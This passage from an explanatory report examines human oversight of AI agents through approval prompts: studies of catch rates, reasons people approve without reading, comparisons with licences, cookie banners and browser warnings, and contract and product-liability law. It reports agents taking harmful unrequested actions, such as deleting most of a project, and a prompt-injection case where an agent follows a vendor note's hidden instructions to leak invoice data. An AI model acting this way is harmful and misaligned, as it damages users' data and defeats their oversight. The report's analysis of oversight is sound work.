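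Feedback may have helped the programmers, who fixed 28% of the hidden errors in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had done. Practice could also explain the rise. The benefit of seeing an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came in the task immediately after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. That comparison involves very few people. If the pattern holds, users of an agent that mostly behaves well will soon lose any extra vigilance they gained from its last mistake.

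Other evidence suggests that how people supervise an agent affects how often it attempts problematic actions more than how well people stop them. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ways of supervising an agent with 48 participants on live websites. When people supervised through a plan, the agent took problematic actions less often, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those actions once they became visible (the catch rate in the earlier formula).

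In Tang and colleagues' study, participants supervising an agent avoided ten of 16 kinds of manipulative design more often than other people using the sites themselves, and avoided two kinds less often. They often avoided a design without noticing the manipulation, because they ended the task when the agent behaved unexpectedly. But supervising also narrowed their attention, and several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen and overlooked the alternatives.

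### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Severity ran from 0, for harm such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible damage to a whole company. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database.

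Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action scoring 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested. This comparison is valuable because, unlike the experiments, it covers harm that occurred in people's own projects. But it includes only flagged sessions, so it can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs in either kind of session overall.

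Manual and automated sessions could be equally dangerous and still differ in the share of flagged sessions that are seriously harmful, if the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in one mode. For example, five of 10,000 sessions in each mode might be seriously harmful, and the systems might flag all five. If they also flagged 75 other manual sessions and 203 other automated ones, 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions would be seriously harmful, compared with 2.4% of the flagged automated ones. Anthropic doesn't say what triggers a flag or how many sessions of each kind it graded, so readers can't check for this.

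Users had also chosen their mode, since automated review was still optional, and those who switched it on may have had different work or better safeguards. Some harm in the manual sessions may have come from commands that a standing rule allowed without a prompt, and such harm would not reflect how people answer prompts. The model that did the grading may have overlooked the same kinds of harm as the model that reviewed the actions. But automated sessions tend to run longer, which gives the agent more chances to do damage in each and probably biases the comparison in favour of manual approval.

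A better comparison would randomly assign users to a mode and count seriously harmful sessions per thousand. If that isn't possible, Anthropic could compare all sessions from the weeks before and after 14 August, when the default changed, since individual users didn't choose the date.

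## Why people approve without reading: contracts, cookie banners and security warnings

People approve AI agents' actions without reading the prompts for at least three reasons. They have seen so many harmless prompts that they stop looking, the text often doesn't explain what the action will do, and careful reading takes more time than it seems likely to save. These problems aren't unique to AI agents, which is why critics compare the prompts to software licences and cookie banners. Browser security warnings are also a useful comparison, because most people heed some of them.

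### Habituation

A prompt interrupts someone who is trying to finish a task. They read it, find nothing wrong and approve, and the work resumes. After enough repetitions, they recognize the prompt by its look and click before taking in the words, which leaves the same log entry as a considered approval.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the agent kept asking for similar ones, and "after that, I stopped caring". Of the same 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. The true figures are probably worse, because the researchers recruited through their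 own contacts and social media and relied on self-reports.

People can also learn the habit from other products. Böhme and Köpsell (2010), in *Trained to accept?*, showed 12 versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily people accepted it. Polite wording, and buttons that presented the decision as voluntary, made them less likely to accept. Even these users, who presumably care more than most people about what they consent to, seem to have learned the habit from years of licence agreements.

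If the habit of approving without reading carries over like this, people may already have it when they see their first agent prompt. That would help explain why the testers in Anthropic's coding study refused so few dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

Attention can also decline through reasonable learning rather than habituation. Someone who has approved 1,000 harmless actions has good grounds for expecting the next one to be harmless too. Unlike habituation, this learning should be selective, so that people relax about familiar requests and stay alert to unusual ones. There is some sign of this among practitioners, 76.6% of whom told Salerno and colleagues that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more closely. For unexpected requests, the figure was 63.6%. But people can slow down for a dangerous kind of request only if they recognize it, which takes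 some reading.

### Prompts that don't show consequences

Someone who approves `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever is in the script, including calls it may make to other files that neither the user nor the agent wrote. The prompt shows only the command that runs the script, so even a user who reads all of it cannot see what the script contains.

Longer commands can be just as hard to judge. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The prompt displayed a small program that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched the result. A single line showing the file's old and new contents would have told the user more. The user could also choose to approve the command and not be asked again about `sed -i`, which edits files in place, so they could easily approve later edits before understanding this one.

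Sometimes the missing information is what the agent did earlier. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Without knowing how the agent made the file, the user can't tell that sending it is forbidden.

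*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* provides the best evidence on how often these problems contribute to damage. It collects 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing files. Most are issues that users filed on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The paper counts user review as a contributing cause in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user's agent was approving actions automatically, for example in a "YOLO mode" that removes the prompts. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. A few reports involved both.

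So in most of the 105 reports, no prompt about the harmful action appeared for the user to misjudge. The problem was coverage more than the catch rate. According to the paper, the prompts are still to blame, because people switch them off to avoid answering hundreds in a session. If that is right, frequent prompts may do more damage by driving people to remove them than by making people careless when they answer. One user of Cursor, another coding agent, turned off its delete protection so that it could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

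We can't judge from these counts how well prompts work, because people post about disasters and hardly anyone reports a prompt that stopped one. The 290 reports include 83 of weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. User review is also the least common of the three kinds of cause, behind model errors, which contributed to 168 reports, and failures in the surrounding software, which contributed to 218. An AI agent did much of the labelling, though the researchers first labelled 100 reports by hand and reviewed the agent's work.

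### Reading that costs more than it saves

A person who attends to every prompt and could understand it might still reasonably skip some. Reading is worth the effort when

> chance that the action is harmful × increase in the chance of refusing it × size of the loss > cost of reading

Suppose that one prompt in 1,000 concerns a harmful action, that reading a prompt takes 20 seconds, and that an hour of the user's time is worth $50. Reading a prompt then costs about 28 cents. If reading raises the chance of refusing a harmful action from 10% to 60%, it is worthwhile when the average harm costs more than about $560. If the prompt is so unclear that reading raises the chance only to 20%, that threshold rises to about $2,800. Uninformative prompts make reading less useful, and a long run of harmless prompts lowers the user's estimate of the danger, so together they weaken the reason to read more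 than either does alone.

Practitioners' accounts fit this calculation. Three of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees pay less attention when the agent is confined to a controlled environment, where a mistake does little harm. Another said that with three hours left to deliver some work, they would test the result and ship it without reading anything. A fifth complained that having to click every ten seconds "kind of defeats the point of being faster". These people mainly hoped the agent would save them time, and each prompt uses up some of the time saved.

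The calculation can also be reasonable for the user and bad for other people, since it includes only the losses the user cares about. An employee may give little weight to a customer's data, and Davidov's wife had more to lose from his click than he did. Users can also misjudge the odds. Even someone who is right that the average prompt isn't worth reading can lose fifteen years of photographs by approving an unusual one without reading it.

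Researchers made the same point about privacy notices long before AI agents existed. McDonald and Cranor's *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* treats reading time as something people give up to use a website. When reading takes a long time and the benefit is doubtful, most people will probably skip it.

### How few people open the contract

Software licences are the extreme case of approval without reading. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

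*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), an earlier version of the paper, describes the design in more detail. The data recorded each page that people in 45,091 households visited and how long they stayed, and the researchers counted a licence as opened if someone spent at least one second on it. Because the shoppers weren't answering a questionnaire, they had no reason to act more diligently than usual. The method would miss anyone who read the licence later, while installing the program, but it's hard to believe that many did.

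Very few shoppers opened the licences, but their choices were consistent with weighing the effort of reading against its benefit. Shoppers were more likely to open the licences of small companies and of somewhat suspicious products such as freeware. Older and richer shoppers also opened more of them, perhaps because they found the text easier to read.

Bakos and colleagues tested an argument that economists and some judges have used to defend unread contracts. They argue that because a seller offers everyone the same terms, a minority of careful readers can protect the rest by taking their business elsewhere. The researchers estimated that sellers would do better to lose every informed buyer than to offer even one favourable term, maintenance and support. This defence works poorly for agent prompts because each user's agent proposes different actions, so one person's careful refusal doesn't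 protect anyone else's files. Careful users can help others only indirectly, for instance by reporting a misleading prompt to the developer.

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) asked 543 people to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. A "quick join" option let people skip the privacy policy, and 74% took it. Everyone saw the terms of service, which would take an average adult 15 to 17 minutes to read, but participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. About 98% of participants missed these clauses, and 93% agreed to the terms.

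The other 7% declined, but only 2% of participants noticed the clauses, so at least 5% refused for some other reason. A refusal, like an approval, doesn't prove that the person read the text, which is another reason to be careful about treating refused prompts as evidence of good judgment.

### How layout changes the answer to a cookie banner

Cookie banners are shorter than licences and usually offer a choice, so researchers can test how the layout changes what people choose. Utz, Degeling and colleagues (2019), in *(Un)informed Consent*, varied the banner on a German shopping website for four months and recorded what 82,890 visitors did. Changing the position alone raised the share of visitors who interacted with the notice from 2.9% for a bar across the top to 37.1% for a notice in the bottom left corner. The corner notice was more likely to cover what visitors had come to read.

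The default mattered even more. Some visitors saw a list of cookie categories with every optional box already ticked, and others saw the same list with the boxes empty. Utz and colleagues compared the results with records from Cookiebot, a company that supplies consent notices to other websites. Among people who either accepted or declined everything, the shares who accepted were as follows:

| | Boxes empty | Boxes already ticked |
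|---|---|---|
| Visitors to the German shop | 0.2% | 83.6% |
| Visitors to about 2,000 Cookiebot sites | 5.6% | 98.8% |

Most people seem to have clicked whichever button dismissed the notice, which accepted tracking under one design and refused it under the other. Of 61 people who had clicked a notice and answered a follow-up survey, 44 said they clicked because the notice annoyed them. Inattention therefore leads to whatever the quickest click does, which isn't always approval. In an agent prompt, the developer decides what that click does.

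But some people made an effort to refuse. When the boxes were already ticked, refusing everything took five or six extra clicks, and Utz and colleagues were surprised to find that about as many visitors refused as when a single button was enough. Others had given up on the choice. Of 94 respondents asked what would happen if they declined, 28 thought they would lose access to the site and 12 thought it would behave as if they had accepted.

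In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested how making the reject button harder to find affects consent. They gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the sites they visited in their ordinary browsing. Moving the "reject all" button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points. Showing more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. In 93.1% of cases, people never went beyond that first page. Afterwards, 25 of the 40 said their answers did not fully match their ideal privacy settings, and they most often blamed the interface.

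The sample was small, young and mostly university-educated, and some participants came through a researcher's own network. That should have favoured careful answers. In a separate survey of 680 consent pop-ups on popular UK websites, the same researchers found that half had no button to reject everything. Where sites described the companies that would receive the data, the descriptions averaged 7,985 words, or about 32 minutes of reading.

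European lawmakers have been trying to reduce the number of cookie banners, with mixed results. Article 88b of the European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, would have let people state their preferences once, through a signal that websites had to respect. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the article on 18 June 2026. A coalition wants it back, according to *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix* (Rijo, 2026). *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* (Dachwitz, 2026) attributes the removal to intensive lobbying.

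The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Websites would have to wait four months after a user refuses cookies before asking again, and some cookies used to measure or limit advertising would no longer need consent, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to settle its position around February 2027, according to Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), and will then negotiate with the Council.

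The waiting period would deal with a problem that agent prompts share, since an agent can retry a refused action within seconds.

### Warnings that most people heed

Browser warnings are the main evidence against the view that people will ignore any prompt. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data from Chrome and Firefox users who had agreed to share it, and counted what happened after 25.4 million real warnings. Some warned of malicious software and others of phishing, in which a fake site tries to steal a password. SSL warnings appeared when the browser could not verify that a site was what it claimed to be. The table gives the share of warnings that people clicked past to reach the site:

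| Type of warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People heeded between about three-quarters and nine-tenths of the warnings about malicious software and phishing. Users who clicked past an SSL warning were not always acting on reflex either. In Firefox, a fifth of them also unticked a default option before proceeding, so they must have looked at the dialog.

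The SSL warnings are the most instructive because people responded so differently to the same kind of problem in the two browsers. Design probably explains part of the gap. Firefox's warning had a picture of a policeman and the word "untrusted" in its title. The number of clicks probably doesn't explain much. Getting past a malicious-software warning took two clicks in Chrome and one in Firefox, but people still did it more often in Chrome.

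Part of the gap also arises because Firefox remembered an exception by default, whereas Chrome repeated the warning at every visit. Someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits another nine times would click past half of the warnings in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. Chrome also gave people no way past the warnings on some sensitive sites, which Akhawe and Felt estimate could account for up to 15 of the 37 percentage points. The Firefox figure is based on only about 11,000 warnings in pre-release versions. The study shows convincingly that ignoring warnings isn't inevitable, but it doesn't establish how much of the difference better wording would make.

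Accuracy seems at least as important. Nearly all the malware and phishing warnings were correct, and people mostly obeyed them, while many SSL warnings resulted from harmless mistakes by site operators. Agent prompts are more like the SSL warnings, or worse, because they usually appear when an action belongs to a certain category, and the user wants most actions in that category.

Technical skill didn't make people more cautious. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, clicked past 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% on Windows. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be more willing to take risks, and these users are also the most likely to run coding agents.

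The other finding is that experiments may overstate how often people ignore warnings. In one earlier laboratory study that Akhawe and Felt review, 53% of all participants clicked past an SSL warning on a bank's website, but only 36% of those using their own passwords did. In another, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them to continue. These results support the suspicion that Anthropic's testers, who had nothing of their own at stake, approved dangerous commands more often than they would have on their own computers.

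Browser makers have since improved their warnings, and Malkin and Egelman (2018) credit the changes with getting more people to comply. In *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, they surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users as they encountered real warnings. They think compliance could still be higher and note earlier evidence that many people don't understand what the warnings mean.

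### Where the comparison with clickwrap fails

The four kinds of request differ in ways that affect whether reading is worthwhile:

| | Clickwrap | Cookie banner | Browser warning | Agent prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who wrote the request** | The seller | The website or a company it hired | The browser maker | The agent's developer, with a command or description from the model |
| **Can people refuse and keep the service?** | Usually not | Often, but refusing may take more clicks | Yes, though they can't visit that page | Yes, though the task may stall |
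| **Is the text specific?** | No, everyone gets the same long contract | Partly, with lists of purposes and companies | Yes, it concerns one site and one type of danger | It names one action, but often not the effects |
| **How soon can harm follow?** | Usually much later, in a dispute | Gradually, and often out of sight | At once or within days | Often within seconds |
| **Whose interest does approval serve?** | Mainly the seller's | Mainly the website's and its advertisers' | The user's, if the warning is mistaken | The user's, if the action is wanted |

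Like a clickwrap agreement, an agent prompt keeps people from something they want until they click, uses wording that another party chose, and leaves a record that someone may cite later. How courts treat a click on unread terms depends on contract law, but the psychology is similar enough that the critics have a point.

Refusing an agent's prompt is more useful than refusing a software licence. A buyer who finds an unfair clause in a licence must accept the whole contract or go without the software, so reading it would rarely change anything. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder keeps both the agent and the folder. The prompt concerns a single action that the user may want to stop, and the provider normally has no interest in the folder being deleted. Agent users therefore have a reason to read that software shoppers lack, so the finding that one or two shoppers in 1,000 open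 a licence is very weak evidence of how many people will read an agent prompt. Participants in Yan's simulated day refused 59.6% of overreach, a far higher rate than we would expect for software licences.

Cookie banners are a better guide to the effects of layout, since there is no obvious reason why a highlighted button or a hidden option to refuse would influence people less in an agent's prompt. Browser warnings are closest in purpose because they also exist to stop a particular harm, but they are designed to make people turn back, and they make continuing the harder option. Agent prompts usually present approval as the normal way to proceed, so the fact that nine out of ten people turn back from a malicious website doesn't mean that as many would refuse a dangerous command.

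Some agent prompts cover more than one action. Claude Cowork can ask for permission to delete files anywhere in a folder for the rest of a session, and Codex can offer to stop asking about a type of command. A user who agrees is approving actions the agent hasn't yet proposed, so even careful reading won't reveal what they are. These broad permissions are the agent prompts most like clickwrap, and they appeal most to people who are tired of being asked.

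## How a click makes a mistake the user's under contract law

In contract law, it usually doesn't matter whether someone read the text before clicking. Courts judge agreement by how a person's conduct would look to a reasonable observer, a principle called objective assent. A shopper who clicks "Buy now" while thinking about something else has still agreed to buy, because the seller can see only the click.

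The main US statute on electronic contracts is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model law drafted by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has enacted it, according to the law firm Proskauer. Under the Act, a click on "I agree" can count as a signature. It can also form a contract with an automated system if the person was free to refuse and had reason to know that the click would complete the deal. The commissioners give the example of a visitor who clicks "agree" below a notice restricting how she may use a website's information. The restriction binds her even if she did not read it, because she was able to see it.

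A click binds someone only if a reasonable person would have noticed the terms and understood that clicking meant accepting them. Lawyers call this requirement reasonable notice. Companies sometimes rely instead on "browsewrap", terms that supposedly bind anyone who uses a site, but Proskauer notes that these can be unenforceable because they are too well hidden.

Courts can also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, under a doctrine called unconscionability. Presumably no court would have enforced NameDrop's clause claiming users' first-born children. The Act leaves this doctrine in place, and the commissioners apply it to fine print. They doubt that a buyer who has never dealt with the seller online agrees to receive all notices electronically when that clause is on page three of a standard form. Consumer protection laws may also forbid companies to disclaim certain kinds of liability.

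A prompt such as "Buy 10 lamps for $400?" would easily pass these tests, because it shows the important facts and the user is free to refuse. A user who approves it would therefore find it harder to disown the purchase than to disown the terms of a software licence.

### The right to undo a mistaken order

Section 10 of the Act gives people a way out of some mistakes. It applies when a person deals with another party's "electronic agent", a broad term that includes an ordinary online checkout. Someone who makes an error can undo the resulting order if

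1. the other party's system gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct the error,
2. they promptly report the error once they learn of it, and say they didn't intend to be bound,
3. they take reasonable steps to return what they received, or to destroy it if the other party prefers, and
4. they haven't used it or benefited from it.

A confirmation prompt affects the first condition. In their official comment, the commissioners suggest that a seller's system could show a "confirmation screen" with the order details, or send back a confirmation that the buyer must accept. Either would give the buyer an opportunity to correct the error, so the right to undo the order would no longer apply. The seller doesn't have to prove that the buyer read the screen or that such screens catch many errors.

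The buyer can still turn to the ordinary law of mistake, but it is less generous. One party's mistake may justify undoing a contract if, for example, the other party had reason to know about it. A seller might suspect a mistake in an order for 10,000 lamps from a private address, but probably not in an order for ten.

A seller can't remove the right to undo through its terms and conditions, even with a clause that makes mistaken orders final. Under Section 10, this right "may not be varied by agreement", and Minnesota Statutes' *325L.10 Effect of Change or Error* (2025) shows the same rule in current state law. The commissioners reasoned that sellers should provide the safeguard instead of contracting around it. A confirmation screen does remove the right, even if the buyer clicks through it without reading.

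The ban on waivers also covers the fallback to other law, but how much this protects buyers is less clear, because the fallback refers to the parties' contract as well as the law of mistake. Massachusetts General Court's *Section 10* omits the reference to mistake.

Section 10 doesn't cover every action an agent might ask a user to confirm, because the Act applies only to dealings between two or more parties in business, commerce or government. An agent that deletes its user's photographs isn't dealing with another party, so section 10 would not have helped Davidov, whatever the prompt displayed.

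### Ten lamps instead of one

Suppose a shopper wants one lamp for $40, but the seller receives an order for ten and charges her $400. Her position under section 10 depends on who made the mistake and who showed her a confirmation:

| | No confirmation | Seller shows her "10 lamps, $400" and she confirms | Only the agent's provider shows her this, and she confirms |
|---|---|---|---|
| **She typed 10 at the seller's checkout** | She can undo the order | No right to undo | Does not arise |
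| **Her agent ordered 10 when she asked for 1** | Probably no right to undo | No right to undo | Unsettled |

If she mistyped the number and saw no confirmation, she can cancel the order, but she must tell the seller promptly, send the lamps back as instructed and not use them. This right covers the order as a whole, so if she plugs in the one lamp she wanted, she may no longer be able to return the other nine.

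A user may be worse off if her agent made the mistake than if she made it herself, because section 10 protects people from an error "made by the individual". The commissioners give the similar case of a buyer who orders 100 widgets and whose own computer system changes the number to 1,000. They call this a "change", and reserve "error" for a buyer who types the wrong number. They say the right to undo an order applies only to errors made by individuals. The Act also generally holds people to what their electronic tools do, and two programs can form a contract that no human has reviewed.

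The user could argue that if the agent's order counts as her act because the agent is her tool, its error should count as hers too. This would fit Nevada's version of the section especially well, because *NRS 719.270 Effect of change or error* refers to "an error made in dealing with" the other party's system without specifying who made it.

Specialists also read the section differently. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that people who had no chance to correct an error can avoid purchases their agents made. Proskauer more cautiously concludes that Section 10 "may be relevant" to misunderstandings, such as when an agent asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food orders 101 two-packs, but that the outcome could depend on the terms of service and general contract law. The commissioners foresaw in 1999 that artificial intelligence might produce agents that act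 autonomously, and left it to courts to adapt the definition.

Another part of section 10, which covers mistakes by machines as well as people, could help her. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can undo an order containing an error the other would have caught by following it too. Suppose the shopper and the store had agreed that the store would check with her before accepting any order above $100. If the store skipped that step, she could arguably undo the $400 order even though her own agent was at fault, so the confirmation requirement would give her a right instead of taking one away.

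Section 10 is hardest to apply when the prompt comes from the agent's provider. The test is whether the *other party's* system gave the person a chance to correct the error. On a literal reading, a prompt in ChatGPT doesn't meet that test when the shopper is buying from a lamp store. The store would reply that she still had a chance to correct the error, and perhaps that a provider running a checkout inside its chatbot is acting for the store. The Future of Privacy Forum assumes that providers' prompts reduce the risk of users voiding purchases.

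The store's confirmation page may not count either if only the agent sees it. The commissioners wrote about showing the screen "to the individual", and a shopper whose agent clicks through a checkout on its own has no chance to correct a mistake.

Approving the agent's mistake could even help the user under section 10. If the agent proposes ten lamps and she approves without noticing the mistake, she has made an error of her own, which is the kind the section covers. But her approval would also weaken any complaint that the agent's provider was to blame.

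### What companies' terms say about agents

The shopper's contract with the store determines whether she has to pay for the lamps. Her contract with the agent's provider determines whether she can recover the money from the provider, and providers' terms make that difficult.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for their inputs and "all Actions", meaning anything the service does on their behalf, such as operating software or processing data. Users also acknowledge that Actions may not "operate as you intended" and that they shouldn't rely on Actions without independent confirmation. Anthropic limits its total liability to the fees a user paid in the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater, though it acknowledges that some jurisdictions don't allow all of these limits. Where the cap applies, a subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most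 $120.

A newer and more detailed clause in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) makes users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do on their behalf, including any purchases. Users must also provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing the agent's actions. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates the clause to 30 September 2026. A separate clause makes users "solely responsible" for actions they take through connected apps.

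Google is most explicit in its *Gemini Business Additional Terms of Service*, which make customers "solely responsible" for configuring agents, authorising their access and supervising them, and for "all actions they perform". Its general consumer terms are less detailed. Loyal Agents, a project that compared the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026, found that all four left users with most of the risk. Google's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $200 or 12 months' fees.

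Under its *Terms & Conditions* (2026), the retailer Target lets customers use only agents that both they and Target have approved. Target treats an agent's actions as the customer's own if they fall "within the scope of your approved permissions". Customers must review the agent's activity and promptly report anything unauthorised. In a dispute, Target considers the permissions in effect at the time, evidence of authorisation and applicable law.

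If an agent with a $100 spending limit orders $400 of lamps, the order should fall outside that clause. But another sentence in the terms covers purchases by an agent "that you have authorized" and doesn't mention limits. If "authorized" applies to the agent rather than the purchase, the customer may be responsible even for an order she had forbidden.

Target's terms are less harsh in practice than they sound. A spokesperson said customers could still return or exchange purchases made through Google's Gemini, according to SlashGear's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*. When that article appeared in May 2026, Walmart and Etsy had not added similar clauses about agents.

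### What another click adds

None of these clauses depends on the user confirming each action. If an agent deletes a folder, Anthropic's terms make the user responsible whether the user approved the command, an automated reviewer allowed it, or nobody checked it. Under the contract between the user and the provider, a click adds little beyond evidence that the user approved the action.

The critics' argument is weaker for lost files. The terms make the user responsible for those before the first prompt appears, so the prompt can't shift that responsibility. Anthropic also kept these terms when it switched to automated review, so the switch is weak evidence of its motives.

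The record of a user's approval could matter if a court refused to enforce the terms. A user might successfully argue that a sweeping clause was unconscionable, or that they had no reasonable notice of it. Either argument would be harder to make about a prompt that named the item, quantity and price. The approval might also matter outside contract law, for example if the user claimed that the agent was a defective product.

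A click has more effect on the contract with a seller. It can end the customer's right to undo a mistaken order, which the seller's terms cannot take away. It can also extend the agent's authority. A customer who set a $100 limit and then approves a $400 order has probably authorized that purchase, even if she approved it out of habit. A click also helps prove who placed the order. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a seller can use any relevant evidence to attribute an order to a customer, and a confirmation from her account is better evidence than a general permission she gave months earlier. Her bank may apply different rules if she disputes the payment.

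The critics' claim that a click shifts responsibility therefore has more force for purchases than for deleted files.

### Error correction as consumer protection

The Act gives sellers an incentive to add a confirmation screen by making mistaken orders reversible where there is none. The commissioners had a good reason to encourage these screens. When someone makes a mistake while dealing with a human seller, there is often time to correct it before anyone acts, but an automated system may ship the goods first. If a shopper who wants one lamp sees "10 lamps, $400" on the screen, they can fix the number immediately, which is easier than sending nine lamps back. The seller also avoids the cost of an unwanted order.

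Whether shoppers gain from this exchange depends on how many mistakes the screen catches and how many people would otherwise use their right to undo an order. Suppose ten shoppers each order nine unwanted lamps for $360, and undoing an order costs $30 in postage and trouble. If there is no screen and all ten undo their orders, they lose $300 in total. If a screen catches 60% of the mistakes, the other four shoppers lose $1,440 in total, assuming that neither the law of mistake nor the store's returns policy helps them. The screen would have to catch about 92% of the mistakes to leave the group better off.

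But many shoppers have presumably never heard of section 10. If only half of them undo their orders, the group loses $1,950 without a screen, and a screen that catches more than 46% of the mistakes would reduce that loss. A generous returns policy strengthens the case for a screen, because shoppers who miss the mistake can still send the lamps back.

For some purchases, users have little right to undo a mistake. The commissioners point out that someone who buys information may benefit just by seeing it, so they can't undo the purchase by returning it. The same problem arises when the value of a purchase changes before the buyer can send it back. If an agent buys the wrong market report, a confirmation beforehand may be the only useful protection, and the user gives up almost no legal rights by confirming.

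The incentive works less well for agents that ask for approval all day. In 1999 the typical confirmation screen appeared once, at the end of a purchase, and showed the shopper her own choices. An agent's prompt may be the user's fiftieth that day and describe a choice the agent made. Section 10 requires only an "opportunity" to prevent or correct the error, so a seller gets the same legal benefit from a screen that catches 10% of mistakes as from one that catches 90%.

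Courts could narrow that gap by asking what the prompt displayed. The commissioners' example is a screen "setting forth all the information the individual initially approved", so a prompt that reads only "Complete purchase?" arguably doesn't give the shopper a real opportunity to notice that she is buying ten lamps. It would be harder to argue that a clear prompt denies her that opportunity just because she had already seen 49 others.

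## Warnings and approvals as a defence in product liability

An agent's mistakes can hurt people who never accepted its provider's terms, such as Davidov's wife. They would have to rely on other law, most obviously product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm that defective products cause. Users can bring product claims too. In either case, the provider can argue in its defence that the prompt warned the user or that the user was at fault for approving, even though the click isn't an agreement with the injured person.

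### Defects, warnings and shares of fault

Most claims against an agent's provider would allege either a *design defect*, meaning that the product was unsafe even though it worked as designed, or a *failure to warn*, meaning that the manufacturer didn't adequately describe a danger. If an agent deletes the wrong folder, the injured person might argue that the design was defective because the agent could delete files permanently, or that the warning was inadequate because the confirmation prompt mentioned only temporary files.

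US states differ on how to prove a design defect. Florida courts use two tests, according to the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). A product fails the consumer-expectations test if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, the injured person must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and that the product wasn't reasonably safe without it.

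If the user was also careless, most states apply *comparative fault*, which divides the loss by each party's percentage of fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, describe the main variants. Suppose an agent destroys files worth $10,000, and a jury would put the user's fault at 45% if the agent never asked but at 55% if she approved the command. (Both percentages are assumptions.) She would recover the following amounts:

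| Rule | Agent never asked (user 45% at fault) | User approved (user 55% at fault) |
|---|---|---|
| **Comparative fault without a threshold** | $5,500 | $4,500 |
| **Comparative fault with a bar at 50%** | $5,500 | $0 |
| **Contributory negligence (any fault bars recovery)** | $0 | $0 |

Her approval costs her $1,000 under the first rule and $5,500 under the second. An approval therefore helps a provider most when fault is split almost evenly and the state has a threshold.

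If the files belonged to someone else, who did nothing wrong, the loss is divided between the user and the provider. Where each defendant pays only its own share, the click reduces what the provider owes from $5,500 to $4,500, and the owner has to collect the rest from the user. Under *joint and several liability*, the owner can collect the whole $10,000 from the provider, so the provider bears the whole loss if the user can't pay.

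Some claims would fail before a court considered the warnings. US courts haven't settled whether software is a product under product liability law, and they generally don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses. It is unclear whether deleted files count as damaged property. No reported decision seems to have applied the rules on warnings to an agent's approval prompt, so the arguments below are by analogy.

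### When a warning protects the manufacturer

Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law from 1965, a seller who gives a warning may "reasonably assume that it will be read and heeded", and a product that is safe for people who follow the warning isn't defective. This rule, which lawyers call the heeding presumption, favours manufacturers.

A provider could argue that a prompt showing `rm -rf` and the path of a photo folder was such a warning. But a warning usually tells people what to do, such as keeping a heater away from the curtains. "Allow this command?" contains no instruction, so it is unclear what heeding it would mean. The presumption would fit better if the prompt said the command would permanently delete 15,000 photographs and advised the user to refuse unless they had a copy.

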